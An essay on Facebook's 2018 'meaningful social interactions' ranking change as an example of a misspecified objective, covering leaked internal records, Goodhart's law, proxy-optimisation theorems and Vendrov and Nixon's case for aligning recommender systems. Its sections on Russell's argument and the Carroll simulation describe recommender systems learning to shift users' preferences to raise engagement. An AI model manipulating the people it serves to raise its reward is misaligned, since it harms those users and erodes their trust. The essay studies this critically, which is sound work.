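# Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" change as an example of a misspecified objective in AI alignment

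## What Facebook changed in 2018 and what the records show

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ordered posts in its News Feed, the scrolling page where users spend most of their time on the site. The new ranking relied on a score the company called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted total of likes, emoji reactions, comments, reshares and similar actions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would serve users' well-being. In the autumn of 2021 newspapers published internal documents in which Facebook employees had written that the change rewarded outrage. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value, use the episode as an example of a misspecified objective, which is a target that leaves out or distorts part of what its designers want.

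The News Feed is a recommender system, software that chooses and orders the items a person sees. YouTube's suggested videos and Netflix's rows of films also come from recommender systems. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains these systems as a response to overload. By 2016, just before Instagram began ranking its feed, Instagram users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

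Ranking software needs an objective function, the number its builders set it to maximise. Until 2012, YouTube's objective was the likelihood that people would click on a video, and sexualised thumbnails became ubiquitous. The company then switched to expected watch time.

Clicks and minutes are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what a company ultimately cares about but can't measure directly. A platform may want people to be glad they came, or to still be customers in five years, but it can't measure either when its software picks the next post. It does have a record of what each user did with each earlier post, including clicks, likes, comments, reshares and viewing time. The industry calls these actions engagement, and Narayanan argues that this is why almost every social media feed ranks mainly by predicted engagement. Developers know that engagement is only a proxy, and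 they add corrections to it.

### The announcement and the other motive

Zuckerberg announced the change on 11 January 2018. He predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook in the short term but that users and the business would benefit in the long term, according to Ingram's Reuters report from that day, *Zuckerberg changes Facebook's focus to be more 'meaningful'*. He cited research finding that passive consumption, especially of video, did less for people's well-being than contact with other people.

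Mosseri (2018), Facebook's head of News Feed, gave the details in *Bringing People Closer Together*. He wrote that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. His examples were a friend asking for advice or travel tips, and "a news article or video prompting lots of discussion". Posts from friends and family would rank higher relative to posts from Pages, the public profiles of publishers, businesses and celebrities. Pages that drew few comments or reactions could lose the most visibility. Mosseri also promised that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Facebook had therefore foreseen that people might game the score by asking for comments, but a post that starts a quarrel without asking for them is harder to class as bait.

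Facebook's second reason for the change was internal concern about falling engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's September 2021 Wall Street Journal report on the internal documents. Original posts from ordinary users had been falling for years, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. One data scientist later wrote that the teams who studied the decline "never really figured out why". *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN Business report on the same body of documents, dates the plan to December 2017, weeks before the announcement.

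The public motive may have been sincere. Hagey and Horwitz describe an internal training video in which an employee said that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn its users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. On that view, encouraging conversation, which Facebook could measure, served both users' well-being and the business. Zuckerberg's forecast was also consistent with this view, since time spent could fall while comments rose.

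### How the score worked

Facebook never published the formula. Narayanan reconstructed it from the company's general descriptions and from the documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked. A first pass cuts the possible posts down to a few hundred. For each of these, a machine-learned model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, react to it with an emoji, comment on it, reshare it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight for that type of action and adds up the results. It then adjusts the sum for how close the user is to the person who posted, and sorts the posts by the final score, with some tweaks for variety. In symbols, for user $u$ and post $i$:

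$$\text{score}(u,i) = c(u,i)\sum_k w_k\,P_k(u,i)$$

Here $P_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $c$ is the multiplier for closeness. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at Facebook chose the weights.

Hagey and Horwitz report the points Facebook assigned to different interactions in 2018. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text for 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare for 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as an internal system for measuring the change's success, whereas Narayanan treats them as the weights in the ranking formula. MSI served both purposes, but the weights in the live ranking may not always have matched the points used to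 measure success.

An example shows what such weights do. The probabilities below are invented; the weights are the Journal's.

| Action | Weight | Family photo: probability | Points | Divisive post: probability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reaction | 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Total | | | 0.55 | | 1.25 |

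The divisive post scores more than twice as much as the photo, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. Nearly three quarters of the divisive post's score comes from a 3% chance that the user will comment. With the other weights unchanged, the divisive post scores higher whenever a comment is worth more than 2 points. An insulting comment adds as many points as a congratulatory one.

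If the photo comes from a sister and the divisive post from a stranger's Page, a closeness multiplier above about 2.3 on the photo puts it back on top. Narayanan argues that if people engaged more with their friends' posts, the model would learn that without a hand-set multiplier. He thinks the multiplier therefore looks like a deliberate attempt to counter the optimization for engagement and serve longer-term satisfaction, which the software could not measure. Facebook's engineers had thus written part of the stated goal into the objective, though they may not have given it enough weight.

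### What employees found

Some of the early results were good. Hagey and Horwitz cite a memo which found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. Tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had declined, as Zuckerberg had said it would, while the fall in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Judged by the internal motive, the change had worked, but in repeated surveys that summer many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

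Publishers complained about the change. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race, while BuzzFeed had trouble finding an audience for its pieces on self-care and animals. "MSI ranking isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions," Peretti wrote. He had a commercial interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of that year. But Facebook's own data scientists took up his complaint in a memo, writing that the company's approach had caused "unhealthy side effects" on public content such as politics and news.

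Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team explicitly attributed the shift to the algorithm change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents spread furthest. All of this is self-report, and a party that campaigns nastily has a motive to blame Facebook for it. The accounts do reveal a way for harm to arise that the worked example leaves out, since the example takes the posts as given and covers only which one is ranked first. By the parties' account, the ranking had also changed which posts people wrote.

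### Attempts at a fix

From 2019, Facebook's integrity team, which worked to improve the quality and trustworthiness of content, concentrated on reshares. A company data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", those that reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. The team later turned to a component called downstream MSI, which raised a post's rank if the model predicted that the post would collect comments and reshares as it passed along a chain of reshares. A post's rank could rise this way even for a user who was unlikely to interact with it. In early tests, weakening the component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

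The integrity team wanted to go further. An undated internal Facebook proposal to remove the reshare part of downstream MSI from all content gives one reason. The classifier that identified civic posts had poor coverage in many countries that Facebook considered at risk, so a fix limited to civic posts would miss much of the trouble there. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg on proposals that included a wider cut. In a memo to colleagues afterwards, quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Stepanov reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," Stepanov wrote.

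That sentence is probably the most important in the documents for anyone interested in objectives. It is Stepanov's summary of a meeting, not a transcript, but if it is accurate, by 2020 proposals to repair MSI had to leave MSI intact. In August 2021, however, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a review of platforms' practice, quotes the company as having removed "all weight" for those predictions on civic content.

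### The "angry" reaction

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted each of the five emoji reactions, including "angry", as worth five likes. Facebook reasoned that a reaction took slightly more effort than a like and so signalled a stronger response. An employee warned at the time that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. By 2019 the company's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on low-quality civic news, civic misinformation and anti-vaccine posts.

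Facebook lowered the weight of all reactions from five to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. Employees had proposed treating anger differently in 2019, but the company declined to distinguish between emotions. Some staff had argued that anger is a core human emotion and that posts that provoke it may be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. In September 2020 Facebook set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook made other changes in the same round, such as no longer counting single-character comments, so the improvement may not be due to the "angry" weight alone.

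The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the Post's headline had the proportions wrong, because people used "love" some 25 to 30 times as often as "angry" and the two reactions had carried the same weight. The Post's own figures support this, with 429 million angry reactions a week against 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five points each, anger would have supplied about 2 billion points a week and love 55 billion. "Five points for anger" is therefore misleading as a description of the whole feed. But the software ranks posts one at a time, so a reaction that is rare overall can strongly affect the posts where it is concentrated. The formula favoured affection in total, but it also lifted a class of bad posts that Facebook could demote with no measured loss of activity.

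Comments probably mattered more than emoji reactions. In the worked example, suppose every reaction to the divisive post is angry and now counts for nothing, while every reaction to the photo is a "love" worth two points. The divisive post still scores much higher, at 0.95 to the photo's 0.43. Narayanan notes that in 2020 Facebook cut the weight of reshares to 1.5 but kept the weight of comments high, and suspects that this fix backfired too, since divisive posts reliably get comments. Narayanan acknowledges that this is conjecture, because few of the leaked documents date from after the first half of 2020.

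### Facebook's reply, and the limits of the documents

Facebook disputed the reporting at once. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The spokesperson added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media, and that research still found meaningful engagement with friends and family to be better for people than the alternative. Both points may well be right, but the data scientists had made a much narrower claim about side effects on politics and news. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of the engineering, was more direct with the Journal: "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited." His remark is close to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends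 to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target.

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, gave the fullest answer in *What the Wall Street Journal got wrong* (2021). He accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations from leaked material and of treating hard questions as if each had one right answer. He also wrote that the drawbacks of some fixes researchers propose outweigh their benefits. The complaint about selection has some merit, since an employee chose which documents to copy and reporters chose which to quote. The point about trade-offs is weaker against the Stepanov memo, where the drawback in question was a loss of MSI.

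Internal records like these are good evidence of what employees measured and believed and what executives decided, but not of how much the change affected society. Facebook's own experiments could not have settled that question either, for a reason Narayanan explains. A platform tests a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else, which works only if one user's experience does not depend on another's. If a ranking change makes a country's politics nastier, it does so for the comparison group too, and the test shows no difference. The Polish party, for example, wrote its negative posts for every voter in the country.

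### What outsiders could observe

Some researchers outside Facebook studied the change before the leak, but they had only public data. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry … News Feed* (2019) summarised a report by NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media. In the first months of 2019, engagement was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017. Stories about abortion, religion and guns did well, and "angry" was the top reaction to political content. Nieman Lab conceded that the same material might have risen regardless of the algorithm. Lists of the most popular stories are also weak evidence of what an ordinary user saw in their feed.

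Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, followed the Facebook pages of more than a thousand local US parties. They found that interactions with Republican posts rose relative to interactions with Democratic ones near the end of 2018, although Democrats were posting more often. They saw no such break on other platforms. Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, an interview with the researchers, gives the counts. In the first half of 2018, users shared Democratic posts 222,297 times and Republican posts 150,862 times. A year later, the figures were 800,659 and 1,684,586, an increase of under fourfold for Democrats and roughly elevenfold for Republicans. The researchers say they cannot identify the cause. The timing also makes the break harder to attribute to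 the algorithm, because it came in the autumn, months after Facebook's announcement and around the midterm elections.

Two later studies cover news and politics more widely. In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw used data from Meta, Facebook's parent company, on 35 large American news outlets. In the year after the change, engagement rose by about a fifth for the less reliable outlets and fell by about a fifth for the more reliable ones. Shaw used web traffic and search data to help check that the shift was specific to Facebook, and tried to account for a separate update favouring "trusted sources" that Facebook introduced at the same time. The reliability scores come mostly from a survey of the public, and Yahoo scores barely above Breitbart and Infowars, so "less reliable" here is closer to "less trusted".

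Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected data on the Pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. They estimate that the political share of posts from those sources rose 15.5% in the first year after the update, relative to what earlier trends predicted, while the number of political posts barely changed. They infer that the update filtered out non-political posts. But their data cover what Pages and groups published, not what Facebook displayed, and a ranking change cannot delete posts from a Page. More likely, non-political Pages posted less because posting had become less rewarding.

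Only one of these outside studies examines people's attitudes. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) starts with a model in which users with extreme views like and reshare more than moderates, so giving those actions more weight lifts extreme items, which then attract more clicks. It then compares Italians who formed their opinions through the internet with Italians who did not, and American Facebook users with non-users, before and after the change. In both countries, it finds evidence that the change contributed to ideological extremism and to affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other. These comparisons assume that the two groups' attitudes would have changed in parallel if Facebook had not changed its ranking. The surveys can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of anything else that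 reached heavy internet users after January 2018, on Facebook or off it.

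## Goodhart's law and Russell's argument applied to the episode

Writers who cite MSI as a warning about proxies point to two different faults. One is that the score left something out. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (2023), want platforms to write values such as support for democracy directly into their ranking, and they use MSI to show how that can go wrong. In their account, Facebook gave priority to communication between friends and misinformation spread further, so one value undermined another.

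Edwin Chen's *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (2022) argues that MSI failed to measure even meaningful social interactions. If an uncle's clickbait video starts an exchange of insults, the insults count as meaningful interaction. Chen worked at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter before founding Surge AI, a data-labelling company. The full essay on the Surge AI blog says Facebook's data scientists regularly found that the experiments that raised MSI most also boosted low-quality content the most. Chen proposes having paid raters score how close a post makes them feel to friends and family, which is a service Surge AI sells. A replacement for MSI would also be a proxy, and Chen acknowledges that user surveys can mislead too, since on several systems survey satisfaction went up when engineers deliberately made the recommendations worse.

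### Four ways a proxy can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people now group under his name. In all four, the proxy stops tracking its goal, but establishing each one requires different evidence.

**Regressional** failure comes from error in the measure. Selecting items for a high score also selects them for a high error, so the top items tend to be worse than their scores suggest. This happens with every imperfect measure, so it must have affected MSI. Estimating how much it mattered would require knowing how meaningful each exchange really was, and Facebook lacked that information.

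**Extremal** failure happens when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. A family photo with ten comments probably means more to people than one with two, but the BuzzFeed post with 16,000 comments didn't necessarily mean more than either. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports two findings that fit this diagnosis. Facebook realised in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and its later user surveys linked wide reach to posts that people judged "bad for the world". The diagnosis also requires that comments were a good measure of how much ordinary posts meant to people, which neither finding shows.

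**Causal** failure arises when acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a builder who picks a windy site and then puts up so many windmills that they slow the wind. To the extent that the well-being research Zuckerberg cited relied on correlations, having close friends may have made people both comment more and feel better. Prompting everyone else to comment would then raise the score without changing well-being. This is a plausible flaw in the case for MSI, but testing it would take an experiment that raised comments and then measured well-being.

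**Adversarial** failure occurs when other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include here the "cobra effect", named after a (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. MSI closely resembles the cobra story. Facebook in effect rewarded publishers and political parties with reach for drawing comments, and they found they could draw more through hostility, which Facebook had not intended to reward.

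This is the best documented of the four, because the producers described it themselves, as in the Polish party's estimate of its own shift to negative posts and Peretti's email. According to *The Social Nightmare*, a newsletter's summary of the leaked documents, media companies and political organisations told Facebook that they disliked promoting inflammatory material but feared they would not reach users otherwise. But Narayanan quotes a former social media producer at Fox News who said the channel would "intentionally post content that would be divisive" to draw comments. He calls this a long-standing strategy at Fox, so MSI may have increased the rewards for an existing practice.

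### Why stronger optimisation can make matters worse

Suppose a post's score $M$ is its true value $G$ plus an independent error $\xi$, and that both follow normal distributions with mean 0. The expected value of a post with score $m$ is then

$$E[G \mid M=m] = m\,\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2}$$

where $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$ are the variances of the value and the error. If the two variances are equal, a post that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. The score exaggerates, but a higher score is still better news than a lower one, and there is no point at which Facebook should stop pushing.

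That changes if the error has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. In the invented example below, value has variance 1. The error also has variance 1 in the middle column, but in the right-hand column the error for one post in a hundred (a quarrel, say) comes from a distribution ten times as wide.

| Score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, occasional huge error |
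|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

The two columns barely differ up to a score of 4, so a company that tested its proxy on ordinary posts would see nothing wrong. Quarrels make up about 7% of posts at a score of 4 but nearly all posts at a score of 8, where the score carries almost no information about value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove general results of this kind. They study the correlation between score and value among the top fraction $\alpha$ of items by score, as $\alpha$ shrinks. If the error is normally distributed, the correlation stays positive and falls towards zero extremely slowly. If value has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the correlation reaches zero and further selection is useless, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's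 law. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of the value, the correlation turns negative and further selection does harm, which is the strong form.

They also suggest a rule of thumb for the thick-tailed case. If score and value have an overall correlation of $\rho$, it can be counterproductive to select more narrowly than the top fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of items. For a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14%. A feed that shows ten posts out of five hundred selects the top 2%, so it would need a correlation of about 0.9998 to stay within the limit.

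It is uncertain whether MSI's errors had long tails. The score computed for a single user was bounded, because no predicted probability exceeds 1. The long tails are in the totals a post collects across millions of people. Publishers were trying to increase those totals, and downstream MSI brought part of them back into the ranking.

Error that is independent of a post's value cannot explain why MSI would favour bad posts. With such error, high-scoring posts are on average no worse than posts picked at random, since extra value can only help a post reach a high score. For MSI to favour bad posts, its errors would have to be larger among bad posts than among good ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in such a case, raising the score can lower the expected value without limit. Facebook found that angry reactions clustered on misinformation and low-quality civic news, which suggests that its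 errors were of this kind.

### When the score leaves something out

Chen's complaint is about error in the measure. Bernstein and colleagues raise a different problem, that the score measures some things correctly and omits others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this second problem. In its model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, people want more of every one, and a resource constraint forces trade-offs. The machine's objective covers only some of the attributes. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because reducing it any further would free resources that could raise the score.

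"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates the effect of an incomplete objective with a content feed. The feed has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality (for example, "meaningful interactions"), diversity of content and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best possible feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the machine ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. A feed that starts with 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, improves for a while but finishes worse than it started, even though its engagement quality has risen from 2 to about 7.1.

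Their main theorem gives two conditions under which such harm is certain. The first is that, for every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach that level is closed and bounded ("compact"). This rules out worlds in which endless gains in one attribute make up for endless losses in another. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level.

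The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that this condition is too weak, because the harm depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall, and in practice a floor may stop them early. He also considers it too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible level, although proxies can fail with those functions too. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. Under this condition, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start.

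Actual Balance seems to describe Facebook in 2017 fairly well if accuracy is the omitted feature, since the feed had some accuracy and would have been worse with none. But Neth stresses that the result holds only in the long run, without specifying how long that is. Facebook also never maximised MSI alone, since it kept demoting engagement bait and adjusting for closeness. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect pressure on whatever MSI omitted, but no estimate of how strong that pressure would be.

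Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to keep revising the objective as the omitted attributes decline. Neth replies that this requires measuring the features that were too hard to measure in the first place. A cruder version requires only that someone notice when things are getting worse and stop optimizing. Facebook's staff did notice, but according to Stepanov, their fixes could not materially reduce MSI.

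### Russell's argument

Everything so far leaves the users' wants as they were. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a more alarming claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), published two years before the Facebook documents. He argues that feed algorithms cause preference shift, a lasting change in what a user wants. His argument has five steps:

1. The algorithms maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items they see.
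2. The more predictable a user is, the easier it is to supply items that the user will click.
3. People with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click.
4. A learning algorithm discovers how to change its environment so as to raise its reward, and here the environment is the user's mind.
5. It therefore learns to make users more extreme.

The passage is about click-through, not MSI, and Russell's later statements concern clicks and engagement in general, so anyone who applies his argument to Facebook's 2018 change has to supply the connection. He has also been more cautious since. On a World Economic Forum podcast after his 2021 Reith Lectures, he was asked how AI drives polarization and replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies keep the data to themselves. He called the available evidence suggestive but not conclusive. In his testimony to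 the US Senate (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*), he based the claim on "theoretical analysis and simulations" and complained that secrecy prevents large-scale experiments.

Step 4 depends on how far ahead the system's reward extends. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a click and leaves the user unchanged. Post B has an 8% chance, but afterwards the user clicks on 12% of posts instead of 10%. A system that ranks by the next click shows A. Over ten posts, starting with B gives 0.08 + 9 × 0.12 = 1.16 expected clicks, compared with 1.0 for starting with A. Engineers who train a system on the ten-post total are therefore training it to change the user, even if they don't intend to. A system that only predicts the next action isn't rewarded for the later clicks, so its objective doesn't favor B.

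Russell assumes that the algorithms optimise over a long horizon. On the podcast he described them as learning to maximise "the long-term rate of clicking". In Narayanan's reconstruction, the MSI formula covers only a user's next actions on a post and doesn't reward changes in that user's later behaviour. Downstream MSI extended further ahead, but along a chain of other people rather than to the same user's later behaviour.

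Facebook's staff also optimised the ranking more slowly, by keeping changes that did well in experiments. They could have kept a change that made users more responsive during the test without anyone having planned that effect. Narayanan says that most such tests can't run for as long as six months. In one that ran for a year, extra notifications raised engagement at first but eventually lowered it. A test of a few weeks covers a longer period than a single click, but is probably too short to reward a slow change in someone's politics.

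Steps 2 and 3 also have problems. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but has no value to the system. Users click more when their tastes are easy to satisfy, and such tastes may or may not be extreme. In his testimony, Russell appeals to "common sense" to support the link between extremity and predictability.

### The search for evidence

In an April 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that current ones do. zdgroff argued that changing people is hard, and that any gain from it would be tiny compared with the noise in the data and the easy gains from showing people what they already like. Narayanan's figures lend this some support, since users on most platforms engage with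 fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.

Another commenter offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them, and they may grow more extreme as a result. The outcome is the same as in Russell's account, but the system does not choose the posts because they change the user. To tell the two explanations apart, the commenter asked whether training would still favour extreme posts if they did not make people more predictable, and guessed that it would, because such posts get clicks in the short term anyway. A defender of Russell answered that if preferences are malleable and the algorithms are strong enough to detect it, the pressure Russell describes follows. The replies included anecdotes about cable news and a Facebook experiment that used reinforcement learning, a method that can train on long-run reward,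 to manage notifications, but no measurements of preference shift.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), published a year later with Russell as a co-author, is the closest thing to a test. It used a model from earlier work to simulate users whose preferences change in response to what they see, and compared a recommender that maximised long-run engagement with a myopic one that served only current preferences. Both drove the simulated users' preferences towards a single spot, but the long-run system did so more strongly.

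To judge whether a shift was unwanted, the researchers estimated how engaging the chosen items would have been to the same users if their preferences had drifted "naturally", which they approximated with a recommender that picks at random. A large gap between this estimate and the actual engagement suggests that the system changed users' preferences to suit its content. By this measure, the long-run system did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than a system they penalised for causing such shifts.

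The simulation supports Russell's argument about long horizons. It also shows that a myopic system can influence people without any incentive to do so, as the forum commenter suggested. But the researchers built the simulated users to be malleable, and Carroll and colleagues write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell's Senate testimony cites this paper for the claim that recommender systems learn to manipulate users, but a simulation cannot establish that about deployed systems.

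Newer work has not closed this gap in the evidence. *SimUSER* (2025) showed only action and horror films to 50 simulated viewers. They came to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations, but they were language models, not people. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews studies of how recommendations affect the range of things people consume and finds that their results often conflict. Field studies are limited by short observation windows and platforms' restrictions, while the results of simulations depend on their assumptions.

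The most relevant field evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The paper attributes this to the recommender, which had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and rearranged their feeds. A lasting change in behaviour can come from a change in the system's model of the user, even if the user's preferences stay the same. Any study that infers a change in preferences from clicks alone has to rule this out.

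In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments, so a system that optimises predicted behaviour favours posts that provoke those reactions. Unlike Russell's account of predictability, this one does not require anyone's preferences to change. Lerman does not test it, but it fits MSI better than Russell's does, because an angry comment is a quick emotional reaction.

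"The algorithm rewarded outrage" can therefore mean that the score was a bad proxy, that producers adapted to it, or that the system learned to manipulate its users. Each could be true without the others. The MSI records contain direct evidence about the proxy and the producers, and the evidence about producers is stronger. They contain almost no evidence about manipulation. Even Germano and colleagues' finding that the change contributed to polarization, if it holds up, would show only that users' attitudes changed. Russell's claim also requires that the system gained by changing those attitudes and learned to do so for that reason.

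## Vendrov and Nixon's case for aligning recommender systems, and the objections

Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that recommender systems could deserve alignment researchers' attention even if they manipulate nobody. They posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2019, more than two years before the Facebook documents became public. Effective altruists use "cause area" to mean a problem where extra time or money might do the most good. Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommender systems were one of the best cause areas available, mainly because the work would also help people align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas. The Facebook news feed comes first in their list of systems whose targets are "only weakly correlated with what users care about".

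Vendrov and Nixon use "aligning recommender systems" to mean any work that brings widely used systems closer to their users' values. A better-aligned system would serve what people would want with more information and more time to deliberate, rather than what they feel like doing in the moment. It would also need less supervision from users. Facebook already let them rank particular friends' posts higher, but almost nobody took the trouble. A better-aligned system would also be less likely to show people traumatising or manipulative material. In one of their examples, users tell the system in plain language that they want to get fit or see more of their friends, and it adjusts its suggestions slightly.

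This definition considers only the user. It leaves out a Polish voter who never opens Facebook but lives with the more negative campaigning that the parties described. A feed could meet the definition and still do that kind of harm if its users, on reflection, liked the political attacks.

### The link to general AI

Vendrov and Nixon expect the two fields to share several technical problems. One is robustness to attack. Intelligence agencies and marketing firms constantly try to game large recommender systems, with far more resources than any team a company could hire to test its own defences. Another is learning what people value from what they write and say, since language carries more information per second than clicks do. Careful human judgments are scarce in both fields, so researchers need methods that work with only a few. Both kinds of system should also be able to explain their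 choices and ask people what they want. Both fields depend on knowing how people reason and how to combine their judgments.

Recommender systems also have billions of users, whereas alignment researchers in 2019 often worked with toy environments. Vendrov and Nixon argue that bad ideas would therefore fail sooner and researchers would develop better intuitions. The MSI episode suggests that deployment gives fast feedback on what the company already measures and much slower feedback on other effects. Facebook could see within months what the change had done to comments and time spent, but its researchers were reporting the effect on Polish parties only in April 2019.

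Vendrov and Nixon concede three risks. Recommenders that seem empathetic and trustworthy could give the public false confidence in AI, and the techniques behind them might stop working on more capable systems. The techniques are also dual-use, because a company could use them to increase anger as well as reduce it. And a partly aligned system might suppress emotions that people are right to feel, such as anger at a genocide. Some Facebook staff had the same worry and defended the "angry" reaction as essential to protest movements.

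### The estimate

Vendrov and Nixon begin with time. Facebook's users spent about 1 billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than 1 billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million in 2017. They work with a total of 2.4 billion:

$$\frac{2.4\times 10^{9}\ \text{user-hours per day}}{24\ \text{hours per day}} = 10^{8}\ \text{users at any moment}$$

On average, then, 100 million people are using these services at once, which amounts to 100 million user-years every year. If that time is 1% worse than it would be on aligned systems, the loss is 1 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year. A QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Vendrov and Nixon extend the unit beyond health to cover how good time on Facebook feels. One commenter admired the post but found it hard to compare better articles with freedom from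 malaria.

They chose the 1% because it seemed conservative, without measuring anything, and they say the result could be wrong by two orders of magnitude in either direction. At the top of that range, the loss would be 100 million QALYs, equivalent to all the time people spend on the services. Much of a loss that large would have to come from effects on users' lives outside the services.

The benefit for AGI is even harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to effective altruists, had put the scale of the AGI problem at 3 billion QALYs a year and guessed that doubling the effort on it would reduce the risk by about 1%. Vendrov and Nixon guess that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10% of AGI alignment, and so reduce AI risk by 0.01 to 0.1%. On those figures the gain is 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, about the same as the direct benefit.

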